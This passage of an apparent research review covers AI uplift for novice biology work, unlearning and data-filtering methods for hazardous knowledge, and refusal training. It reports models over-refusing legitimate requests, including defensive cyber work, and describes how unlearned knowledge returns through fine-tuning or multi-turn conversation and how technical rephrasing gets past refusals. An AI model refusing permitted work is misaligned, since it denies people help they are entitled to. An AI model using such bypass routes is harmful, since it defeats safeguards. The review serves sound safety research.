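The partial results look better for AI. Hong and colleagues split the main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, and the difference was statistically significant. This is only modest evidence because it covers one task among several and a subset of the participants, but it is consistent with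 the step-by-step results.

Models that beat virologists on a test didn't help as much as their scores suggested, possibly because experts write the test questions and include the right technical terms and relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a task teaches things that text does not.

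Novices seem to gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study with eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study used models from about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. A proxy test done entirely on a computer may therefore overstate how much a model helps novices in the laboratory.

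The trial could also overstate what participants can do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people work on each task separately. Someone who completed every task would still not have shown that they could set up a laboratory and run the whole project alone.

### What newer models change

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) suggests that bad advice explains more of the failures than first appeared.

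They looked at a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them together. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made it look as if most people had failed at the hands-on work. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces, and according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong joining method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

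Choosing the pieces means reading sequences on a computer, so a better model could fix this without anyone becoming more skilful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. That remains a prediction, because better advice helps only if novices follow it, but I would not treat the 2025 result as a good estimate for current models.

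In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that a lack of laboratory experience was never much of a barrier. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. More than half of the novices without AI in the trial grew cells successfully, which fits this argument. The trial's designers had expected far fewer to succeed at a task that people usually learn from a mentor. The very low completion rate for the full sequence fits the argument less well, although a longer trial might have ended differently.

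Even a large uplift in the laboratory may imply a smaller, though still very serious, increase in the real danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

Repeating the trial for every new model isn't practical. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop VCT, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running similar trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers could keep using for models released in between.

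## Does removing adjacent knowledge remove the hazardous knowledge?

Some developers use proxies to remove hazardous knowledge from a model as well as to measure it. They hope that a model that loses expert virology will also lose whatever it knows about biological weapons. Li and colleagues released an unlearning method with WMDP for this purpose, and other teams have since filtered proxy text out of the training data. Both approaches can bring scores on proxy questions close to chance, though filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, which is easily reversed. Nearly all the evidence on both approaches concerns proxy knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself.

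### How CUT and RMU work

The first release of the WMDP paper introduced a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The conference version by Li and colleagues presents a revised method under the name RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which later papers use. Both versions fine-tune a trained model so that text about the hazard scrambles its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. CUT pushes the activations in a direction derived from keywords for the hazardous topics, while RMU uses a random direction.

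For texts in the forget set, the training moves the activations towards a meaningless target:

forget loss = average over tokens *t* in the forget set of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

*h*′(*t*) stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, *u* is the fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far along *u* the target lies. The squared double bars denote squared distance. Li and colleagues found that when activations in an early layer are unusually large, later layers have trouble processing them, so the model stops giving sensible answers on the subject.

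For texts in the retain set, the training keeps the activations where they were:

retain loss = average over tokens *t* in the retain set of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖²

where *h*(*t*) stands for the activations of the original model. The method minimises a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

A larger *α* protects general ability but reduces forgetting. The right value varies widely between models. With CUT, the team chose 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B.

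None of this required writing or collecting weapon recipes. The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and includes the papers the question writers had used. For computer security, the team gathered passages from the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate how much practical detail about attacks each one contained, and kept those rated at least 9 out of 10.

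The biology result is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues trained the model to forget papers that supplied the answers to the WMDP questions, though they didn't train on the questions themselves. A low score afterwards shows that the model can no longer use what those papers contain, but it is weaker evidence that the model has lost hazardous knowledge from other sources.

### What the models lost in 2024

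These are the results for CUT, in per cent. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cyber | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| General knowledge (all of MMLU) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
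| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

This was a clear advance at the time. An older method, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5% and reduced its rating for ordinary conversation from 7.33 to 1.00, while CUT reduced that rating only to 7.20. RMU gave similar results on the same two models and on a third, Mixtral-8x7B, whose biology score fell from 74.8% to 34.0% and whose general knowledge score fell by about one point.

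Most of the damage doesn't show in the overall MMLU score, because virology is one of 57 subjects and a model can lose all of it with little change in the average. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and much of that material is green in the paper's colour scheme, meaning a model should keep it. Zephyr kept nearly all of its college biology, so the damage was local, but it affected the people with the best reasons to ask a model about viruses.

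Li and colleagues also tested CUT on non-hazardous subjects. When they used it to remove law from Zephyr, the model's score on the targeted law questions fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to preserve, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics left the mathematics score almost unchanged, though that score was only 34.6% to begin with and had little room to fall. The law result suggests that the loss of virology was not specific to biology, and that CUT does not reliably separate a subject from closely related ones.

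One cause is the retain set. The team had built a set of harmless biology papers for the purpose but used general Wikipedia text instead, because the model relearned what it was supposed to forget when the retain and forget sets were similar. Wikipedia text avoided that problem, but it gave the training almost no information about which parts of biology to protect.

The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry. They thought WMDP's chemistry questions were useful for measurement, but were unsure that removing the knowledge would do enough good to justify the loss of general ability. They were also warier of unlearning computer security than biology, since defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers. In biology they could point to some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, that a model could lose without much harm to medicine.

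### How lasting and how precise is unlearning?

Unlearning might erase knowledge or only stop the model from using it. Li and colleagues checked for remaining knowledge with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. After RMU, the probes picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But when the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on text about computer security, its cyber score recovered. They did not treat this as a problem for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because such a company can unlearn as the last step before release. The problem remains for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

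*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) later confirmed the problem when it tested several well-known unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and found that none prevented relearning. The models were retrained on different questions from the ones that measured recovery, so they had probably kept much of the knowledge after unlearning. Some of the recovery may be test-taking skill, since O'Brien and colleagues found many of the questions guessable.

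Newer methods make relearning slower. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) started from NPO, an unlearning method that treats the forget texts as examples of bad output. NPO lowered Zephyr's biology accuracy to 26%, but retraining on just 60 examples brought it back to 63%. With the paper's added protection, the same retraining brought it to 36%. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), a different addition also reduced how much knowledge came back, even among models that had forgotten equally well at the start. This comparison is fairer than many, because a method that forgets less has less to recover. Neither result shows that the knowledge is gone, and an attacker could retrain on more than 60 examples.

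Retraining isn't always necessary to recover the knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that knowledge that seemed forgotten when models were asked single questions often returned during ordinary conversation. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3-8B answered about 25% of the biology questions correctly at first and 48% on a second attempt, without any hint about which answers were wrong. After RMU, it answered 27% correctly both times.

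Pan and Wang suspect that RMU's steadiness comes from making the model rigid on the subject without deeply erasing its knowledge. When the testers told the original model that an answer was wrong, it nearly always changed the answer, but the RMU model did so only 18% of the time. This rigidity could still be useful against casual misuse, but it might look like real forgetting in a probe or a single round of questions.

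Researchers have also tried to make unlearning more precise. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used methods, and points out that it pushes the activations for all forget texts towards a single point. This destroys far more than the link between a text and the words that should follow it, and the paper's own method tries to break only that link. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly calls RMU non-selective, and proposes moving only the parts of the activations that matter most for the forget set.

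Unlearning can also work without a random direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction associated with truthfulness instead, and the models still lost the WMDP knowledge but scored higher on a truthfulness test. Pushing activations in a chosen direction can therefore add a behaviour as well as remove knowledge. A developer who checks only WMDP and MMLU could easily miss this side effect.

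### Filtering the text before training

If hazardous knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what they filtered out of the data. To filter hundreds of millions of documents, they counted a document as hazardous if it resembled the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set.

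Their full filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from the forget set to make a blocklist. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in. This cheap check passed about 92% of documents.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which to remove. The team trained it on examples of proxy documents and general biology that experts had labelled, plus general text that a language model had labelled.

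The classifier stage took about 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. Anyone who can train a model can afford this, although the same percentage of a much larger training run would still be expensive.

The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong version used only the blocklist and deleted every document it caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that uses better text. The weak version did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it deleted 4.96%. In the weak version, the team replaced the deleted documents with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had judged acceptable, so that the model still saw plenty of science.

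The unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right. On the harder subset, where models never see the answer options side by side, filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Filtering did not appear to reduce common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

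The effect on harmless biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested it with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. That makes sense for testing knowledge that everyone agrees a model should keep. But CUT damaged virology most, so the comparison leaves out the subject most at risk. A filter that removes nearly one document in ten because of its vocabulary probably removes a good deal of ordinary virology too.

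Filtering's main advantage was that it made the knowledge harder to restore. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of proxy text, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while in the other models it was only suppressed.

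O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot, since someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the constraint, because even WMDP's proxies were expensive to produce and a file of truly hazardous text would be harder to make. But they also say that nobody knows how the effort of making such a file relates to how well it works. A small amount of very explicit text might teach a model more than a large amount of proxy text, and testing this would have required creating the explicit text.

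A filtered model can still use hazardous information that it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget-set papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The team notes that someone who can already find the right document gains less from the model. The model's help would still matter if it could combine several documents that the person couldn't.

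Filtering seems better suited to removing facts than behaviour. Other teams found that removing toxic text sometimes left models less able to avoid producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and warns about its cost, errors and the loss of good data.

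### A filter tested on synthetic documents

Anthropic ran a similar experiment that covered nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of recognising hazardous documents. The two best relied on a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. One gave the constitution to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

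They had no labelled documents on which to compare the classifiers, so they generated some. For harmful documents, they had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answers everything, respond to WMDP questions. For harmless ones, the ordinary version responded to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They then scored each classifier with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

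where precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small model 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small one.

Scores that high are weak evidence of performance on a real corpus, where harmless documents vastly outnumber harmful ones. If only one document in a thousand is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones, most of the documents it flags will be harmless. A developer can reduce these errors by raising the threshold for flagging, but the classifier will then miss more harmful documents.

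In the same experiment, when the team added Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the filtered model's score on WMDP went up slightly instead of down. The classifier with the best score on synthetic documents had made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, which all came from a model answering exam questions. A paper or forum post might contain the same knowledge but look nothing like an exam answer.

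At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in harmless science, code, prose or general knowledge. Filtering lowered the score as intended, but the unfiltered model was already so close to chance that there was little hazardous knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues left the question of later fine-tuning to future work.

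Both studies relied heavily on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues used its forget set to define hazardous text and its questions to measure success. Chen and colleagues defined hazardous text with their constitution, but used WMDP to choose between classifiers and to judge the filtered model. They also read samples of the real documents that the filter had flagged, and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This checked only the filter's precision, because they would not have seen the harmful documents it missed. Neither team tested its models on questions more hazardous than WMDP's, so neither has even the limited evidence that Li and colleagues got from their 122 withheld questions.

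### Medicine as a stand-in

Another way to study filtering is to treat a harmless subject as if it were dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, since they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Because medical questions are safe to publish, the researchers could test for medical knowledge directly.

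The study filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, so that a page about farming could stay in the data while a sentence on infections was removed. At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could have matched the token-filtered model's grasp of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other subjects.

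Filtering's advantage over unlearning depended on the kind of filtering. Retraining a model to normal medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The second gap is much smaller than the tenfold gap in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. The two studies differ in subject, model size and the methods they compared, so the tenfold figure may not hold elsewhere.

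Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medical text as the stand-in in *DETER*. They filtered it out of the main training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to get worse at predicting it. A model with a billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to relearn the material as it did after filtering alone.

These experiments show that developers can remove a subject when they are free to collect examples of it. Knowledge of how to develop weapons is different, because everyone is trying to avoid collecting examples of it. A test closer to the real problem would filter out only biology, or only the less sensitive parts of medicine, and then measure how much of the rest of medicine the model had lost.

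### Neighbours can also restore the knowledge

Unlearning and filtering on proxies depend on knowledge carrying over between the proxy and the hazard. If it carries over easily, removing adjacent knowledge weakens the hazardous knowledge, but any adjacent knowledge that stays in the model, or that someone adds later, can help restore it. If it hardly carries over, whatever adjacent knowledge remains does little to restore the hazardous knowledge, but removing the rest had little effect. Developers therefore need forgetting to spread to the hazardous knowledge more readily than learning does.

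Removing adjacent knowledge may also remove hazardous knowledge, because a model that doesn't understand how viruses replicate can make little use of a protocol for making one. But adjacent knowledge is not always enough to recover the hazardous knowledge. A model that understands replication perfectly well still can't deduce an exact genetic sequence it has never seen. In Bostrom's terms, data hazards should be harder to rebuild from adjacent knowledge than idea hazards.

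The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, models kept plenty of general biology, and the weak filter even added documents close to the boundary, yet proxy knowledge stayed low. Adjacent knowledge wasn't enough to supply it, at least in models of that size. But Li and colleagues found that a retain set of harmless biology interfered with forgetting. Their fine-tuning test may be stronger evidence that adjacent knowledge matters, but the paper is inconsistent about the retraining text. According to the appendix, it was the harmless computing corpus, which covers topics such as databases and operating systems, but according to the graph's caption, it was the forget set. If the appendix is right, ordinary computing text was enough to bring back knowledge about attacks.

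Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a genome model regained knowledge that data filtering had removed by learning from related data, although its predictions remained too unreliable to be easily weaponised.

Models can also learn a subject from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents, after its developers had selected for English. They also point out that their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but the relevant text is whatever improves medical ability, and some of it may not mention medicine. A filter trained on proxies adds a second gap, because it detects text that resembles material near the hazard rather than the hazardous material itself. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, even small increases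 in labelling errors made the filters much less effective.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model was tiny by current standards, and they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that get past the filter, or from a few examples in a prompt.

A developer therefore has to decide how much adjacent knowledge to remove. Removing more makes it harder for a model to rebuild the hazardous knowledge, but it also removes more ordinary science, such as useful virology. Better tools can ease this trade-off somewhat. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for example, trains a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. When the subject was biology, this method removed more of that knowledge than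 filtering did for the same loss in other subjects, and it was less affected by mislabelled text.

A company that runs its own models can also give different users different versions. Li and colleagues proposed serving an unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security researchers, and Rathi and Radford suggest the same for filtered models. Removing a wide margin of adjacent knowledge from the public version would then do most users little harm. The company would have to check who its approved users are, and it would still hold a model with all the hazardous knowledge. Developers of open-weight models don't have this option, since they can't control who downloads the fuller version.

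## How much dangerous detail does refusal training need?

A few hundred refusal examples with no dangerous answers can teach a model to refuse most openly harmful requests. It is much less clear whether the model will also refuse an expert's question about a dangerous experiment, because researchers have mostly tested everyday harms such as theft and hate speech.

### What a refusal example contains

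In standard refusal training, a model learns to predict the refusal one token at a time:

loss = −[log P(*r*₁ | *q*) + log P(*r*₂ | *q*, *r*₁) + … + log P(*r*ₙ | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *q* is the request and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the tokens of the refusal. Only these tokens are training targets, so the model is not trained to write anything dangerous.

The refusals can be very plain. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents, paired 80 harmful requests from a public collection with eight short stock refusals, used in rotation. The rest of the training set was 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. Refusals are also cheap to produce. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 3,000 of them for about $0.70.

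Developers don't always have to invent the requests either. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) started from harmful web pages that were already public and had a model turn each one into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why.

Some stronger forms of refusal training do need dangerous answers in the training data. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that when one version of Llama 3 refused, it did so within the first five tokens in 478 of 480 cases. Such a model has to decide from the request alone, and it rarely stops once it starts to answer. The team therefore trained models to break off partway through harmful answers. Across six kinds of attack, the average success rate against Llama 3 70B fell from 70.6% with ordinary refusal training to 8.8%.

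To do this, the team needed 3,000 harmful answers, which they got from a model they had fine-tuned to be harmful. Their requests covered general harms. Doing the same for biological weapons would require a set of dangerous answers that developers are trying not to create.

### How specific must the request be?

A developer who writes only requests and refusals still has to choose how technical the requests should be.

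| Request | Example in neutral terms | What a model could learn from it | Danger in writing it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare topic | A question that mentions biological weapons | To avoid the subject, including its history and arms control | Almost none |
| Named task | A request for instructions for making a biological weapon | To refuse when someone states a harmful goal | Very little |
| Expert question | A question about why one step of a laboratory procedure keeps failing, with the organism and conditions but no purpose | To recognise dangerous help from its technical content, or to refuse virologists | Some, because a collection of these shows what experts worry about |

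Requests that name a harmful task are the easiest to write and the safest to share. But a competent attacker has little reason to state the goal, so the most important requests probably look like expert questions.

Proxy questions are a poor way to fill that gap, because developers mostly want models to answer them. The WMDP questions, for example, are technical and already public, and scientists and security researchers ask questions like these for good reasons. Proxy questions can measure knowledge without requiring objectionable answers, but a developer who pairs them with refusals trains the model to withhold legitimate science. Some models already withhold it, as Llama did in Epifantsev and colleagues' open-ended test.

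No one appears to have compared otherwise identical models trained on requests at each level of detail, so the evidence for any particular level is indirect.

In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested finished models on 3,000 harmful requests they had built around specialist terms for hazards that regulators have listed. The requests covered six fields, including biology and chemistry. GPT-4.1 broke safety policies in 50.3% of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.9%. This suggests that safety training that works on plain requests can fail on technical ones.

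The figures probably overstate the problem, though. Jiang and colleagues kept only requests that drew a harmful answer from at least one of three smaller models, so they selected for requests that get past safety training. Both tested models also date from 2025, and the test can't show whether more technical training examples would have helped.

### A few hundred examples go a long way

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of how the amount of safety data affects a model. The researchers fine-tuned three openly available models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The requests in the safety examples came from a public dataset of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

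Even 100 examples made the models less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful, with no clear loss of general ability. A model trained with 2,000 examples responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest, a set that researchers still use to measure over-refusal. These questions resemble dangerous ones, for example by asking where to "shoot" a photo.

Pham and colleagues later measured the effect of smaller doses on Llama 2 7B, drawing on the same pool of safety examples. These are their results for examples chosen at random:

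| Safety examples added to 20,000 others | Harmfulness score, from 0 to 4 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 50.7% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14.4% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7.1% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 500 examples, while over-refusal kept rising as the team added more. Choosing the examples well also helped. With 150 examples, the harmfulness score was 1.48 when they were chosen at random, 1.32 when they were spread evenly over categories of harm, and 1.19 when they were spread evenly and included only refusals of harmful requests.

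*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 harmful requests in a training set of 2,000. After this training, Llama 2 70B complied with none of XSTest's harmful requests and 1% of those in another set, but it also failed to comply with 36% of XSTest's harmless requests.

These results come from fairly small or old models and mostly from plainly worded harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested crime, hate speech, controversial opinions and unsafe everyday advice. Maini and colleagues made refusal dialogues about harms such as harassment, fraud, hacking and privacy violations, and their list includes neither biology nor chemistry. None of these studies reports separate results for expert questions in either subject. A developer can conclude that a few hundred examples will teach a model to refuse, but not that the model will also refuse dangerous questions about virology.

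### Do refusals carry over between kinds of harm?

If refusals carried over completely from one kind of harm to another, developers could train on theft and fraud and leave weapons out of the data. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It introduced circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues later compared with filtering. The team split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from the different categories.

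Each model resisted requests well in the category it was trained on. Its protection against other categories depended largely on how closely they resembled its training data, and training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities gave wider protection than training on cybercrime. This is a reason to expect that protection learned from everyday crime would carry over only partly to expert biology. But the comparison is imperfect because circuit breaking trains on harmful answers, and the effects of training on plain refusals might spread more or less easily.

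Links between categories appear stronger in experiments that damage a model's safety training. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained two small models to stop refusing in a single domain, and their refusals also weakened in unrelated domains. Refusals in different domains therefore seem to depend partly on the same mechanism, at least when training removes them.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for that shared part in the models' weights. They set to zero the weights that most supported one kind of harmful answer, at most about one weight in 100,000. Removing the weights behind malware answers also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They had excluded requests that belonged to both the training and test categories, so overlap between the requests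 doesn't explain the result.

Orgad and colleagues found a clearer separation between harmful answers and general ability in safety-trained models than in models without safety training. In one model with published checkpoints, the separation grew gradually during training. Safety training therefore seems to build something fairly general, which is encouraging for training on substitutes. They tested five kinds of harm, none of them biological or chemical.

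A shared mechanism would help with biology only if the model recognised the request as harmful. Requests for malware and hate speech are usually easy to recognise, but a question about a failing laboratory step may not be. Orgad and colleagues found that recognising harm and producing it are separable abilities, so evidence that harmful answers share weights does not show how well recognition carries over from one subject to another.

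Even a change in a request's grammar can limit how well refusals transfer. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions and others to refuse the same content phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. If refusals don't transfer fully from "How do I…" to "Write a guide to…", developers should be cautious about assuming they transfer from burglary to virology. A direct test would train models on plain refusals in every harm category except biology and then try expert biology requests, but none of these studies did that.

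### Does the model learn the danger or the vocabulary?

The argument for thin examples is that a capable model already knows a great deal about weapons from pretraining, so the refusal data only has to teach it to decline dangerous requests, without explaining which techniques are dangerous. If this is right, it would explain why such small amounts work, and thin examples should work better as models learn more science. It would also create some tension with filtering, since a model that never learned which techniques are dangerous may not recognise a request for one, although it would also have less help to give.

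The argument against using examples with little dangerous detail is that a model can fit them with a simpler rule than judging whether a request is harmful. If every harmful request in the training data contains an alarming word and few harmless ones do, the model can get nearly every example right by reacting to those words.

Models do seem to learn to refuse partly on the basis of alarming words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmful requests that eight openly available models had answered and added one unrelated alarming word to each. The requests still asked for the same thing, but refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. One of the models almost never refused a set of harmless requests, but adding the most alarming words to them raised its refusals by 37 points.

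The same pattern affects people doing legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

Phrasing matters as well as vocabulary. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reworded requests for help with scientific misconduct as questions about whether the same action would be acceptable. Refusals rose from 52% to 88%, although the models recognised nearly all the reworded requests as misconduct. Models can evidently recognise that something is wrong and still help with it, which weakens the argument that pointing at existing knowledge is enough for refusal training.

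Recent models have largely stopped refusing the easier harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they refuse 0.4% to 2.8% of harmless requests in XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder.

Both arguments are probably partly right, but the second is more worrying for weapons. An expert's question may contain no alarming words, so a model that relies on such words to recognize dangerous requests would miss it. Adding technical requests to the training data may only teach the model to treat technical terms as alarming, unless the developer also includes similar harmless requests with helpful answers.

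### Training on a written policy

Another option is to tell the model where the line is. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way of training reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to apply a written safety policy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model requests sorted by safety category, each with the policy for its category, and record its reasoning and answers.
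3. Use a grader model that can read the policy to discard poor examples.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a grader that can read the policy scores the model's answers.

Nobody has to write the answers by hand. OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025), which also trains models to reason from written rules, describes ordinary refusal training as poor at handling unfamiliar attacks.

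Later work suggests that this kind of training doesn't require much data. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues trained reasoning models on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies and improved their safety by 40% on average.

Si and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more cleanly by keeping the same 200 harmful requests and changing only the responses. In one version, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation before each refusal. Llama 2 70B then complied with 96% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 64%, and still complied with almost no harmful ones. It also relied less on alarming words. The improvement required no additional dangerous detail. This is good evidence, though only for everyday harms, that requests with little detail can be more useful for training when the responses explain the refusal.

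A policy can still contain hazardous information. A general ban on helping with biological weapons reveals nothing hazardous, but the model must then decide which virology questions it covers. Listing the most sensitive techniques would settle more cases, but it would also be a serious attention hazard because it would point readers to those techniques. Deliberative alignment calls for extra care because it teaches the model the policy's content, which users might be able to extract.

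### Safe completions: judging the answer

Refusal training, with or without a policy, usually teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. This works badly for dual-use subjects, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details to a neutrally worded question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

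Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, graders give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

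reward = *h* × *s*

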